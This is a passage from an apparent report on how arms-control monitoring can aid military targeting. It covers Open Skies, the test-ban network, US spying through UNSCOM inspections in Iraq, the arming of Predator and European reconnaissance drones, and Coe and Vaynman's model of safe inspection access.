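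When the United States announced in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said that Russia appeared to be using pictures taken under the treaty to plan precision strikes on critical infrastructure in America and Europe. He published no evidence, and Russia had reconnaissance satellites that could photograph the same places. American officials also objected that Russia had restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. The United States left in November 2020 and Russia in December 2021. The remaining members, most of them European, kept the treaty in force without the two countries whose forces mattered most to it.

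Commercial satellites had meanwhile made the treaty's sensor limits look outdated. In 1992, images sold from the French SPOT satellites had pixels ten metres across. Those from WorldView-3, which an American company launched in 2014, have pixels about 31 centimetres across. That is still not quite as sharp as the treaty's 30-centimetre limit, because the treaty measured how close two objects could be and still look separate, which usually takes more than one pixel. But by the mid-2020s companies were selling satellite radar images with a resolution of 25 centimetres or finer, at least twelve times sharper than the treaty allowed for radar. Satellites can also take images of a country without its permission or advance notice.

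Commercial satellite images are not shared on equal terms. In March 2025 the United States temporarily cut off Ukraine's access to those it had been receiving through an American government programme. Under the Open Skies Treaty, one member could not have done that to another.

### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. To detect violations, the signatories planned a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Seismic stations record shaking in the ground, hydroacoustic stations pick up sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect very low-pitched sound in the air. Others test the air for radioactive particles, and some of these also test for radioactive gases. The stations send their data to a centre in Vienna, which passes the raw data and its own analysis to every signatory.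 The centre leaves it to governments to judge whether anyone has broken the treaty.

The network is of little use for targeting, mainly because it records explosions after they happen and cannot find a missile silo or a command post. It also locates explosions only coarsely. The treaty lets an on-site inspection cover up to 1,000 square kilometres, a circle about 18 kilometres in radius, because inspectors may need to search that much ground. By comparison, the rounded silo coordinates in the START treaty were accurate to about a kilometre.

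The test-ban network does collect some information unrelated to nuclear tests. In 2023 seismologists from the Norwegian research institute NORSAR and their Ukrainian colleagues reported that they had used the network's seismic sensors near the town of Malyn to identify more than 1,200 explosions that occurred in northern Ukraine in 2022. Such data could help with the "assess" step of the targeting cycle by showing that a strike had landed. The method worked because the sensors were close to the fighting. Most battlefields have no such station nearby, and an army that wants to check its own strikes can usually get better information from a drone.

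The larger weakness is that each host country runs the stations on its territory. In August 2019 an explosion during a Russian weapons test near the White Sea killed five nuclear specialists. Within days several Russian radioactivity stations stopped sending data to Vienna, and a Russian official said sending it was voluntary. Sharing data with everyone prevents one government from keeping an advantage to itself, but a host with something to hide can still withhold the data.

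The treaty has still not entered into force because it lacks ratification from nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The signatories built most of the network anyway, and about nine-tenths of the planned stations and laboratories are now certified. The network detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. It also supplies data to tsunami warning centres, which gives countries with no interest in nuclear weapons a reason to keep paying for the network.

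## Weapons inspections used for spying in Iraq, 1991–2003

After the 1991 Gulf War, foreigners installed and ran the sensors in Iraq, unlike in the test-ban network, where each host country runs the sensors on its own soil and can switch them off. Iraq complained for years that the foreigners were spying for the United States. In 1999 American officials confirmed that the United States had listened to Iraqi security forces with equipment installed through the inspections. Two months later a newspaper reported a second operation, which the inspectors' leaders apparently had not known about.

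### A commission that ran on loans

The UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission, or UNSCOM, as part of the 1991 ceasefire. UNSCOM had to find and eliminate Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with ranges over 150 kilometres, then monitor the factories that could make more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) handled nuclear weapons. Inspectors could go anywhere without notice, take samples, fly over sites and install remote-controlled monitoring equipment. Tucker (1996), who had served as an UNSCOM inspector, called the inspection system the most intrusive international one yet in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*.

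UNSCOM had these powers but very little money or staff. Governments supplied and paid nearly all its specialists. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Status of the Implementation* (1994) lists donated cameras, computers and communications systems, which came with technicians to install and initially operate them. One government gave more than 50 cameras. The United States lent a U-2 spy plane, which had flown 290 missions for UNSCOM by April 1996, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996). UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, was on loan from the US State Department.

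UNSCOM also gave information away when it borrowed equipment, because it had to tell the American government before each U-2 flight which places it wanted to photograph. Inspectors had instructions not to take orders from their governments, but Tucker thought national interests still influenced many of them, "if only unconsciously".

### The cameras and their radio relays

UNSCOM began using remote cameras in May 1993. For the first three years, each site stored its footage and logs of its electricity use on magnetic tape. Inspectors drove out from Baghdad from time to time to collect the tapes, so they might not learn of suspicious activity until long after it happened.

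In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, UNSCOM started sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio. Relay stations along the route amplified each signal and passed it on to UNSCOM's monitoring centre in a former hotel. Iraq had put up a 92-metre antenna mast near the building two years earlier. Inspectors could now watch distant factories almost live. UNSCOM's report of April 1996 mentions the "recently completed repeater system". *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling* (1996), which American engineers presented at a conference that February, describes the radio links.

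The size of the camera network is less certain. Gellman (1999) reported in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N*, a Washington Post investigation, that the monitoring system grew to more than 300 sites. But Tucker wrote of cameras in "dozens" of factories, and *Remote Monitoring of Dual-Capable Biological Facilities in Iraq* reports more than a hundred cameras. The figure of 300 probably includes sites that inspectors visited but did not film.

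Gellman reported that the American technicians who built and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden extra antennas inside the structures. The antennas picked up the microwave links that Iraqi commanders used to talk to their infantry and armoured units. The system's main designer worked for US military intelligence, and at least two other technicians worked for the CIA's clandestine service. The designer's team made repeated "maintenance" visits between September 1995 and June 1996. The designer told UNSCOM so little about these visits that he clashed with its director of operations, an American air force colonel whom Washington eventually recalled.

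The relays were useful because microwave links are hard to overhear from a distance. Each link sends a narrow beam from one high point to the next. By the rule given earlier for radars, a dish three metres across at a wavelength of five centimetres produces a beam about 670 metres wide after 40 kilometres. An aircraft or satellite outside the beam receives a far weaker signal. Camera relays also need high ground and a clear line of sight, so the people choosing their locations had a plausible reason to build near the Iraqi military's links. According to Gellman's sources, those people placed some relays close to important junctions in the Iraqi network.

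In this report's terms, the spying was misuse of access. The intercepted traffic had almost nothing to do with banned weapons, and one inspector told Gellman that UNSCOM had no interest in an Iraqi army corps's "troop rotation policy". Limits like those in the Open Skies Treaty would not have prevented the spying, because they apply to declared sensors, and this was a secret antenna that could have been hidden just as well in a lower-resolution camera.

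### How strong the evidence is

The US government has never confirmed the hidden antennas. Gellman relied on anonymous officials and on documents he described but did not publish. He also reported some apparent corroboration. UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained bursts of radio transmission from the ground when U-2s passed overhead. An Iranian agent in Baghdad noticed encrypted transmissions and suspected an American listening operation. British intelligence intercepted the agent's message and in May 1997 asked the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, for an explanation. These details make the story more believable, but all of them became public through Gellman.

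Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who led UNSCOM until 1997, doubted the story. He told Gellman that the relays stood in the open under Iraqi control and that Iraqi counterintelligence agents took them apart "all the time", so they would have noticed a part that did not belong. This is a serious objection, but to find a disguised antenna in a foreign-built relay, the agents would have had to know what the relay should contain. TIME magazine reported in January 1999 that American agencies hid miniature receivers in lamps, signposts and gutters.

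Official reactions changed between January and March. On 7 January 1999 a senior American official told reporters that the United States had not put its own agents on UN teams. When Gellman asked about the antennas, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department would not repeat any categorical denial. Their refusal is weak evidence, since governments often decline to comment on intelligence. But the account gives dates and job titles, and UNSCOM's own records show that the system it describes existed. The account is probably true, though nobody has publicly produced one of the antennas.

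### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM approved

UNSCOM's leaders did know about a different operation, which targeted the people hiding Iraq's weapons. In 1995 a senior Iraqi defector, Hussein Kamel, said that the units guarding Saddam Hussein also moved banned materials to keep them from inspectors. Scott Ritter, an American inspector, asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners, and Ekeus approved their use in 1996. Inspectors carried the scanners around Iraq and recorded the security forces' coded radio traffic.

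The recordings included warnings that inspectors were on their way and orders to hide things. Lippman and Gellman (1999) explained in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* that the recordings arrived too late to help on the day of an inspection, because specialists in Britain, Israel or the United States first had to decode and translate them. But UNSCOM learned from them how the concealment worked. The recordings also contained information about Saddam's personal security, and Ekeus said he had warned members of the Security Council about this overlap in early 1997.

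In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping and replaced the portable scanners with automatic receivers that sent Iraqi signals by satellite to the NSA. American officials said the old method had become too dangerous for inspectors, who might be caught with the equipment. Ritter said Washington had pushed the British and Israelis out to get full control. Both explanations could be true. Washington gave Duelfer and Butler, the Australian who had succeeded Ekeus, whatever it considered relevant to UNSCOM's work, and kept the rest. UNSCOM could not check the selection, and its officials grew so suspicious that the Americans arranged for them to look at raw material at the NSA's headquarters.

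That summer, according to Ritter's account in the Village Voice's *A Most Unusual Collection Agency*, a specialist working for UNSCOM in Baghdad told him that the volume of data was enormous and that it looked like a mass collection effort outside UNSCOM's purpose. The specialist was apparently an Australian intelligence officer. Butler denied that he had handed any UN function to the Americans.

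This operation fits the idea of drift much better than the hidden antennas do. UNSCOM started it, with good reason, to find weapons. The targets stayed roughly the same, but control of the data passed to a government that also wanted to remove Saddam. The hidden antennas, if Gellman is right, served American military intelligence from the beginning. Officials told him they had wanted their own source, which would keep working even if UNSCOM changed.

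### Whether inspections picked bombing targets

On 16 December 1998, hours after the inspectors left Iraq, American and British forces began four days of air strikes called Operation Desert Fox. They fired about 415 cruise missiles and hit more than 100 targets, according to Arms Control Today's *UNSCOM Future Uncertain After Strikes on Iraq*.

Some of the targets matched organisations that UNSCOM had been tracking. *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say* (Lynch, 1999), in The Boston Globe, noted that the strikes had hit the Special Security Organization, the headquarters of the Republican Guard and the home of the official who ran both the concealment effort and Saddam's personal protection, but said it "remains unclear" whether the Americans had used the intercepts to choose targets. *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, in Arms Control Today, later summarised the January newspaper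 reports more firmly, saying they had found that the information helped Washington with its targeting.

In interviews with TIME, American officials conceded that the NSA's receivers had recorded details about possible bombing targets, but one senior intelligence official said the information "helped us only moderately". The officials had an interest in playing it down, but American satellites could locate a large, fixed headquarters without help from an inspector. Intercepts would have been more useful for learning which buildings mattered and who worked or slept in them.

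The intercepts could therefore have helped with the "find" and "fix" steps of the targeting cycle, though no public evidence connects a particular intercept to a particular bomb. Any intercepts that did help more likely came from the approved operation than from the hidden antennas, which Gellman's sources said the United States had abandoned before the inspectors left.

Even without proof, Iraq had reason to suspect the inspectors, because bombs had fallen on the units they had spent three years listening to. Any government in that position would probably have suspected them. Iran has since made similar accusations against nuclear inspectors.

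### A new inspectorate

Inspections had already ended when the spying reports appeared in January and March 1999. Iraq had stopped weapons inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, then let the inspectors back for a month under threat of attack. After the bombing it refused to readmit them. The reports made it much harder to revive UNSCOM, which Russia already wanted to abolish. James Rubin, the State Department's spokesman, argued that Iraq was a unique case and set no precedent, because other countries accept inspections voluntarily. That seems to make the damage worse, since those countries are freer to refuse inspectors they suspect of spying.

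In January 1999 the Security Council set up a review panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim. Fourteen of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. According to Gellman's sources, the CIA had told one of them, Duelfer, about the hidden antennas. The panel's report, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels* (Amorim, 1999), recommended that the UN employ more of its inspectors directly, buy its own technology, set specifications for all monitoring equipment in Iraq, including power units, and have qualified people maintain it. It also recommended that intelligence flow "one-way only", from governments to inspectors, and that nobody use the monitoring system for purposes outside the Council's resolutions. The panel did not suggest inspecting the hardware jointly with Iraqi engineers.

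In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* explains how the commission applied the panel's ideas and where it still depended on governments.

| | UNSCOM | UNMOVIC | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Governments lent and paid most specialists | The UN hired specialists on its own contracts and trained a reserve from more than 50 countries | Governments still lent a few medical and communications staff |
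| Equipment | Governments lent or donated most of it | UNMOVIC bought most of its own | Governments supplied some unusual items, such as ground-penetrating radar |
| Overhead images | The United States supplied satellite pictures and a U-2 | UNMOVIC bought commercial satellite pictures that showed details of about 60 centimetres | UNMOVIC still used a lent U-2 and Mirage aircraft |
| Intelligence | Inspectors sent recordings to foreign agencies for decoding | One office and the chairman received all intelligence, and none went back | Governments still decided what to share |

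A share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for most of this, so UNMOVIC, unlike UNSCOM in its early years, did not have to ask governments for money.

### How the new rules worked

Iraq did not admit UNMOVIC until November 2002. In less than four months, UNMOVIC's teams carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no inspector had visited before. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the war, Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council in early 2003 that Iraq had given access everywhere the inspectors asked, with only one delay. The staffing rules may have helped, but the American troops gathering in the Gulf gave Iraq a stronger reason to cooperate.

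No report like Gellman's has emerged about UNMOVIC. This is weak evidence that UNMOVIC was not used for spying, because the hidden antennas went unreported for about three years and UNMOVIC spent only a few months in Iraq.

Intelligence agencies expect to hear whether their information was any good, and UNMOVIC acknowledged that its one-way rule, which kept it from telling them, may have discouraged some from sharing it. One tip did lead inspectors to a stash of documents, but Blix said in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that they never found another, and that the papers might have belonged to a scientist who took work home. It is hard to know how much better the tips would have been if UNMOVIC had offered something in return.

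The delay in resuming inspections probably did more harm. Iraq had no UN weapons inspectors from December 1998 to November 2002, and UNMOVIC later found that Iraq had carried out prohibited missile work in those years. The Amorim panel had warned that a long absence would make it difficult to re-establish what Iraq possessed. Blix's teams then had a few months to make up for almost four years without inspections before they withdrew on 18 March 2003, just before the invasion.

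The rules also did nothing to stop governments from intercepting UNMOVIC's communications. UNMOVIC obtained its encryption with a member state's help and accepted that the most capable countries might be able to read its messages. Its priority was to keep Iraq from learning where the inspectors would go next.

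## Reconnaissance drones that were armed, 1994–2026

The United States hid its antennas in Iraq, but it armed the Predator drone mostly in the open, and many of the orders are now public. The Predator, an aircraft that its crew controls remotely, first flew in 1994 and spent seven years on reconnaissance before it fired a missile in combat.

### A camera over Bosnia

In early 1993 President Clinton complained that neither the military nor the CIA could find the Serb guns shelling Sarajevo. On 12 July a senior Pentagon official, John Deutch, ordered a drone that could fly 500 miles from its base, stay over an area for at least 24 hours, carry 400 to 500 pounds of sensors and send back pictures by satellite. His memo, included in the National Security Archive's *Predator* (2014), called for an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft, although the purpose of finding the guns was to let someone act against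 them.

From March 1996 the US Army flew Predators over Bosnia to support the troops enforcing the Dayton Accords, which had ended the war. This was the closest the Predator came to verification. Army commanders complained that it flew too rarely to be much use.

The manufacturer, General Atomics, had thought about weapons from the beginning. *Predator's Big Safari* (Whittle, 2011) reports that the company built wing attachment points that could hold light missiles. In 1996 the House of Representatives approved a provision for $10 million to test guided weapons on drones, but the Pentagon opposed it and Congress dropped it from the final bill. A retired general told Chris Woods, in *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike*, that people at the Pentagon and the CIA disliked the idea because they thought weapons would distract a surveillance aircraft from its main job of finding targets.

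### The laser of 1999

During the 1999 air war over Kosovo, NATO kept most of its aircraft above 15,000 feet (about 4,600 metres) to avoid Serbian missiles. Predators could fly lower, under the clouds, and see vehicles that the pilots could not. But the pilots had no way to watch the video, so controllers in Italy had to describe each target by radio. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Predator Grew Teeth* (2009) reports that controllers would identify a building by its orange roof when the pilot could see many orange roofs.

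On 14 April the Air Force told Big Safari, its office for urgent and unusual projects, to put a laser designator on the Predator within three weeks. A designator shines a laser at a target, and a guided bomb or missile steers towards the reflected light. The engineers replaced the Predator's camera turret with one that the Navy used on helicopters, which combined an infrared camera with a laser. On 2 June, the day before Serbia accepted peace terms, a Predator operator followed a Serbian military vehicle to a garage or barn and marked the building with the laser. An attack aircraft then dropped a 500-pound bomb on it.

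Air Combat Command, which managed the Predator fleet, then removed the lasers because they were not an official requirement, put them into storage and reinstalled the old cameras. General John Jumper, who had suggested the lasers while commanding the US air forces in Europe, took over Air Combat Command in early 2000 and was furious when he found out. The episode counts against the idea that the Predator drifted into attack, since ordinary administration had moved it back towards reconnaissance and a general had to intervene.

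### Jumper's order and the Hellfire

On 1 May 2000 Jumper's headquarters announced that the idea of the Predator as just a reconnaissance aircraft "no longer applies". The Predator would now help direct attacks, and the command would begin arming it. The headquarters called this "the next logical step", a phrase the sponsor of the 1996 provision had also used. Jumper wanted to shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it, and if one aircraft did both, nobody would need to describe orange roofs to a pilot.

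On 21 June an officer briefed Jumper on three possible weapons. Two were experimental Air Force designs that would not be available in quantity for years. The third was the Army's Hellfire, a laser-guided anti-tank missile weighing about 100 pounds (45 kilograms). Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator* reports that the Army had more than 11,000 in stock and that fitting one to the Predator would cost as little as $485,000. The Navy already guided Hellfires from helicopters with the same model of laser turret that Big Safari had used over Kosovo, so the 1999 project had already done part of the work of arming the Predator.

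In July Jumper promised $3 million, half of one per cent of the Predator programme's cost. The engineers still had to make sure the missile would not wreck the aircraft. On a helicopter, a spring holds the Hellfire on its rail until the rocket pushes with 600 pounds of force. That much force might have torn off a Predator's wing, so they had to lower the release force to about 235 pounds, and they also strengthened the wings. The exhaust worried them less after they calculated that the missile would be 16 feet beyond the Predator's nose within a quarter of a second.

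### Was an armed Predator a cruise missile?

The law delayed the project longer than the engineering did. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It defines a cruise missile as an uncrewed, self-propelled vehicle that stays up by "aerodynamic lift" for most of its path (Reagan Library, 1987). The ban covered such a vehicle if it was launched from the ground and was a "weapon-delivery vehicle".

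An unarmed Predator fitted the treaty's definition of a cruise missile but did not meet the second condition, that it deliver a weapon. Carrying a Hellfire missile, it seemed to meet both. The treaty measured a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. A Predator cruising at 80 knots, or about 148 kilometres an hour, covers roughly 3,600 kilometres in 24 hours, well within the range the treaty banned.

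Under another clause, if either country tested or deployed a cruise missile for delivering weapons, every missile of that type counted as a weapon. On a strict reading, firing one Hellfire from one Predator would have made the whole fleet illegal, including aircraft that carried only cameras. The prospect of losing the whole fleet was unusually strong protection against arming a monitoring aircraft.

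The State Department's general counsel took the strict view. In September 2000 Air Force officers warned one another by email that the opinion would be a "serious setback" for the Predator and for plans to build purpose-made combat drones. Jumper wrote to the Air Force chief of staff that the opinion should not be allowed "to stand or to ripen". Until the government settled the question, Big Safari could not attach a missile to a complete Predator, so the engineers took off the wings, propped them on sawhorses, and wired a test missile on one wing to the computer in the fuselage.

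Richard Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism coordinator, made the counter-argument. He had been a State Department official when the treaty was negotiated. According to Whittle's account in the National Security Archive collection, Clarke argued that a cruise missile by definition had a warhead and the Predator did not. The Predator was a platform that carried missiles, had landing gear and was meant to return to base.

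The treaty's definition mentions neither a warhead nor a one-way flight, so on that wording alone the State Department probably had the better case. Clarke's reading fits other clauses better. The treaty measures a cruise missile's range to its "point of impact", but an aircraft that lands has no such point. It also assigns each missile a number of warheads and describes launchers as fixed or mobile mechanisms, whereas a Predator takes off from a runway. The negotiators seem to have been thinking of missiles and made no clear provision for reusable drones.

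On 21 December 2000, Jacques Gansler, the Pentagon official responsible for buying weapons, told the Air Force that the treaty permitted an armed Predator. The same decision cleared the X-45A, the first American drone designed from the start to carry weapons. The written reasons are still classified, so it is unclear how much Clarke's argument mattered. Both he and the reviewers had a stake in the outcome, since Clarke wanted to use Predators against Osama bin Laden and the review committee belonged to the Defense Department.

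Russia later complained that American armed drones broke the INF Treaty, and the United States replied that a reusable aircraft was not a missile. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), with each government accusing the other of violations.

### The first strikes

On 23 January 2001, engineers chained a Predator to a concrete pad in California and fired a Hellfire missile from it. The missile, which had no live warhead, hit a tank three miles away. On 16 February the same Predator fired another in flight. In both tests, soldiers or technicians on the ground marked the target with a laser. On 21 February a Predator used its own laser to guide a live missile.

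Jumper ordered the Predator armed almost two months before the CIA's director agreed to fly even an unarmed one over Afghanistan, which counts against Woods's claim that bin Laden was the catalyst for arming the drone. Bin Laden does explain why the armed version went into use so quickly. In September 2000 unarmed Predators twice filmed a man analysts believed was him, but the United States could not organise an attack in time.

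On 11 July 2001 the White House told the Pentagon and the CIA to have armed Predators ready for Afghanistan by 1 September. This was the largest step in the whole process, but the Air Force could present it as the completion of a test. On the same day it wrote to ten members of Congress that it was moving $2.275 million between programmes to complete a Hellfire "demonstration" and work out tactics. The National Security Archive says the real purpose was to prepare for a possible mission to kill bin Laden.

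The first strike came on 7 October 2001, the opening night of the American war in Afghanistan. Whittle and Woods both give this date, and the Smithsonian curator Roger Connor, quoted by Bowman (2016), places the first shot at the start of operations that month. Butz (2021), in *Beneath the Crosshairs*, dates the first strike to 12 November, but an earlier strike must have occurred, because two generals who ran the air campaign described the October one to Woods. Butz may mean the first strike on an al-Qaeda leader, which he also places in November.

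That night an Air Force crew at CIA headquarters in Virginia followed a convoy to a compound near Kandahar, believing that it carried the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. The missile destroyed a vehicle outside and killed some men assumed to be his bodyguards, but Omar escaped. F-16 fighters with 1,000-pound bombs were waiting 20 miles away. Chuck Wald, the general in charge of the air campaign, learned of the strike when he heard an unfamiliar voice on his radio give permission to fire. His deputy, David Deptula, told Woods years later that he was still not certain who had given the order.

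Using the F-16s would have meant passing the target to Wald's staff, and the dispute over who was in charge would probably have come up before anyone fired. Arming the Predator removed both the delay that had frustrated Jumper in Kosovo and a chance to object.

In December 2001 Jumper, by then Air Force chief of staff, approved a requirement to fit every Predator with Hellfires. In 2002 the Air Force changed the Predator's designation from RQ-1 to MQ-1, replacing the R for reconnaissance with an M for multi-role. Armed Predators still spent most of their time watching. *Unarmed and Dangerous* (Holland Michel, 2020) reports that Predators and the larger Reapers that followed released fewer than four weapons per hundred flights before 2014. During the campaign against Islamic State, from 2014 to 2016, the figure rose to about 17.

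### European drones bought unarmed

At least five European governments also started with large reconnaissance drones and later armed them or decided to. The Predator therefore doesn't seem to have been an exception, even though it had an unusually determined general behind it.

| Country | Reconnaissance use | Decision to arm | Main stated reason | Role of parliament | Armed flights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
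| Britain | Reapers over Afghanistan from 2007 | 2008 | Supporting troops on the ground | No separate vote | From 2008 |
| Italy | Predators from 2004, later Reapers | US approved the weapons sale in 2015; Italy included funding in its 2021 defence plan | Protecting troops | Received the defence plan | Unclear |
| France | Reapers over the Sahel from 2014 | September 2017 | Striking sooner after finding a target | A Senate report recommended arming; no separate vote | By January 2020 |
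| Germany | Leased Herons over Afghanistan from 2010 | April 2022 | Protecting soldiers abroad | Social Democrats blocked arming in 2020; the budget committee approved weapons in 2022 | Unclear |
| Netherlands | Reapers in service from 2022 | May 2023 | Avoiding the delay of handing a target to another weapon; protecting troops | Passed two motions that helped bring the decision about | First on 20 August 2026, with practice munitions |

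The Dutch government explained in unusual detail why it changed its mind about arming its Reaper drones. Its 2011 requirement for the aircraft did not include weapons. In November 2019 parliament asked whether the government should update the requirement, and in January 2020 the Ministry of Defence answered that it had no plans to arm the aircraft but was studying the possibility and the cost. When the first Reapers were about to arrive in 2021, Janes was still reporting that the Dutch would not arm them. Parliament then expressed support for arming them in a second motion.

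The Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Materieelprojecten* (2023), the letter that told parliament of the decision to arm the Reapers, makes much the same case as Jumper did in 2000. It argues that the crew of an unarmed Reaper must pass what it has learned to another weapon system, and that the armed forces can lose the initiative during the delay. The ministry said that threats had changed since 2011 and stressed that trained people would decide on every shot.

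Earlier conversions made the Dutch one easier. The Netherlands chose the same weapons as France, which spared it the work of integrating the software, and it already had most of the munitions for its F-35 fighters. The ministry still expected to invest €100 million to €250 million. It had planned for the armed Reapers to reach their first stage of readiness in the third quarter of 2025, but *Netherlands flies armed MQ-9A for first time* (Barton, 2026) reports that the first armed flight came about a year later, with live-weapon flights still to follow.

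The table includes only countries that chose to arm their drones, which makes the European record look more like a rule than it is. In March 2020 Holland Michel reported that 12 of the 95 countries with active military drones were confirmed to have armed ones. Most of the others had drones too small to arm, but 14 countries owned drones that could have carried weapons and very probably did not. Arming was therefore common among countries with large drones, but far from universal.

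Unlike the early Predator, the Reaper was built to carry bombs and missiles. For governments that bought it unarmed, "reconnaissance only" was therefore a policy, and changing that policy was easier than redesigning the aircraft would have been. Political opposition delayed the change for years in Germany, but the Dutch parliament pushed for it, so requiring a vote does not necessarily make arming less likely.

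The stated reasons may also be incomplete. Holland Michel cites research in the Middle East in which some officials said their countries had acquired armed drones mainly for prestige.

Britain no longer treats reconnaissance as a separate stage that comes before arming a drone. It has replaced its Reapers with the Protector, whose manufacturer finished testing it with the Paveway IV guided bomb and the Brimstone missile on 18 June 2026, according to The Aviationist's *Protector RG1 Completes UK Weapons Qualification Testing* (2026).

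### Drones that stayed unarmed

The American Global Hawk is much larger than the Predator but has never carried weapons in service. It can lift about 3,000 pounds of equipment, several times what Deutch asked of the Predator, so its role explains this better than a weight limit does. It flies at up to 60,000 feet (18 kilometres) and surveys large areas with cameras, radar and radio receivers. The Hellfire was designed for helicopters flying below 2,000 feet, and Big Safari had to modify the missile's software to fire it from the Predator's usual 15,000 feet. At four times that height, the Global Hawk would have needed a different weapon, and the Air Force already had bombers.

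US Customs and Border Protection flies the Predator B, essentially the same aircraft as the Reaper, to detect people crossing the border from Mexico. The aircraft could carry missiles, but the agency has kept its drones unarmed because it has no authority to bomb the people it detects and no use for armed aircraft.

Peacekeeping and ceasefire-monitoring drones had stronger political protection against being armed. The United Nations began flying unarmed drones over the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo in December 2013. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) used them from 2014 to 2022 to monitor the fighting in eastern Ukraine. The OSCE decides by consensus, and both Russia and Ukraine are members, so either could have vetoed a proposal to arm its drones. The mission's staff were also unarmed civilians who needed permission to cross front lines.

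Payload mattered more here. The OSCE's main long-range drone was the Camcopter S-100, a small helicopter that lifts about 50 kilograms, barely enough to carry a Hellfire missile without its launch rail. The model could still be dangerous. In 2013 the defence company Thales demonstrated an S-100 carrying a 30-kilogram radar that could detect moving soldiers up to 15 kilometres away.

The early Predator had also monitored a peace agreement, in Bosnia. But the armed forces of one country owned it and could send it to another war or change its equipment without asking Bosnia or the other signatories of the Dayton Accords. The OSCE's drones operated under a mandate that OSCE members had to renew, and Russia blocked the renewal in March 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

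The UN's case is less clear-cut because its commanders in Congo could use surveillance from an unarmed drone to plan an attack. Their force included attack helicopters and a brigade with a mandate to fight armed groups.

### Marking targets for others

A drone does not need weapons to take part in a strike. Its crew can find a target and send the coordinates to an aircraft or an artillery unit, or hold a laser on the target while another aircraft fires. According to an Air Force count in Holland Michel, American Predators and Reapers used their lasers this way more than 1,660 times between January 2010 and February 2017.

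France did this routinely before it armed its Reapers. In October 2018 a Reaper over Burkina Faso found a convoy of more than 15 motorcycles. The crew watched the riders, decided they were terrorists and sent their position to two Mirage jets, whose attack caused more than 12 casualties. The Dutch also practised the technique before their first armed flight. Defence Industry Europe's *Unmanned MQ-9 Reaper flies for the first time in Dutch airspace* describes a Reaper designating targets for simulated strikes.

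Armed drones, too, may do more damage by finding targets than by firing. According to official Turkish figures, missiles from Bayraktar TB2 drones killed 449 people during Turkey's 2018 offensive in Afrin, in northern Syria. Other strikes on targets the TB2s had found killed 680.

Handing a target over for others to strike keeps a second group of people involved, but they may know less than those who watched the video. In December 2011 an unarmed American Predator filmed a group of people on a mountain pass near the border between Turkey and Iraq. American analysts thought they might be Kurdish fighters and passed the information to Turkey under an intelligence-sharing agreement. Turkish aircraft then attacked and killed 34 civilians. The United States had carried out the "find" and "fix" steps of the targeting cycle for a strike it did not control.

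Smaller sensors and automatic analysis of drone video are making this kind of help cheaper. Export rules have also loosened. Since April 2018, American manufacturers have been able to sell unarmed drones with laser designators directly to foreign armed forces, without the vetting that goes with a government-to-government sale. A buyer that already has aircraft with laser-guided bombs can then use the drones to mark targets for them, as the US Air Force did over Kosovo in June 1999.

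## Theories of how monitoring can invite attack, 2017–2023

States rarely agree to limit their weapons, and when they do, they often allow less inspection than a suspicious rival would like. Between 2017 and 2023, several researchers in the United States tried to explain why. Some studied how inspections can make a country easier to attack, and others how satellites and radars can push a crisis towards nuclear war.

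### Enough access, but not too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse unrestricted inspections because inspectors who can see everything can also see how to attack. This refusal helps explain why rivals keep paying to arm when they could often reach the same balance of power by agreement. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete because unrestricted inspections could remove that fear.

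They argue that a deal must give the monitoring side enough access to catch cheating often enough to deter it. But the access must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would do better by attacking, or by building weapons to exploit what it has learned, than by keeping the deal. If deterring cheating requires more access than is safe, no deal is possible. If satellites and spies can catch cheating on their own, the states can make a deal without inspections.

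The minimum comes from comparing what a cheat stands to gain and lose. Suppose that building a banned weapon in secret costs a state 1 unit and has a 20 per cent chance of success in the current year. Success would leave the state 35 units better off than getting caught, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 35 − 1 = 6. Staying in the deal is worth 10 units more than getting caught, and the state gives that up if it either completes the weapon or gets caught. If inspectors catch an unfinished programme with probability p, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8p). That equals 6 when p is 0.5, so the inspectors need at least an even chance. (The numbers are invented. The formula is Coe and Vaynman's, without their discount for future gains.)

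Now suppose the weapon could be at any one of 100 sites and inspectors choose sites at random. They need 50 visits for an even chance of finding it. The inspected state also hides missile launchers around the country, and every ten visits reveal the positions of three. It can expose up to 12 launchers without tempting its rival to attack.

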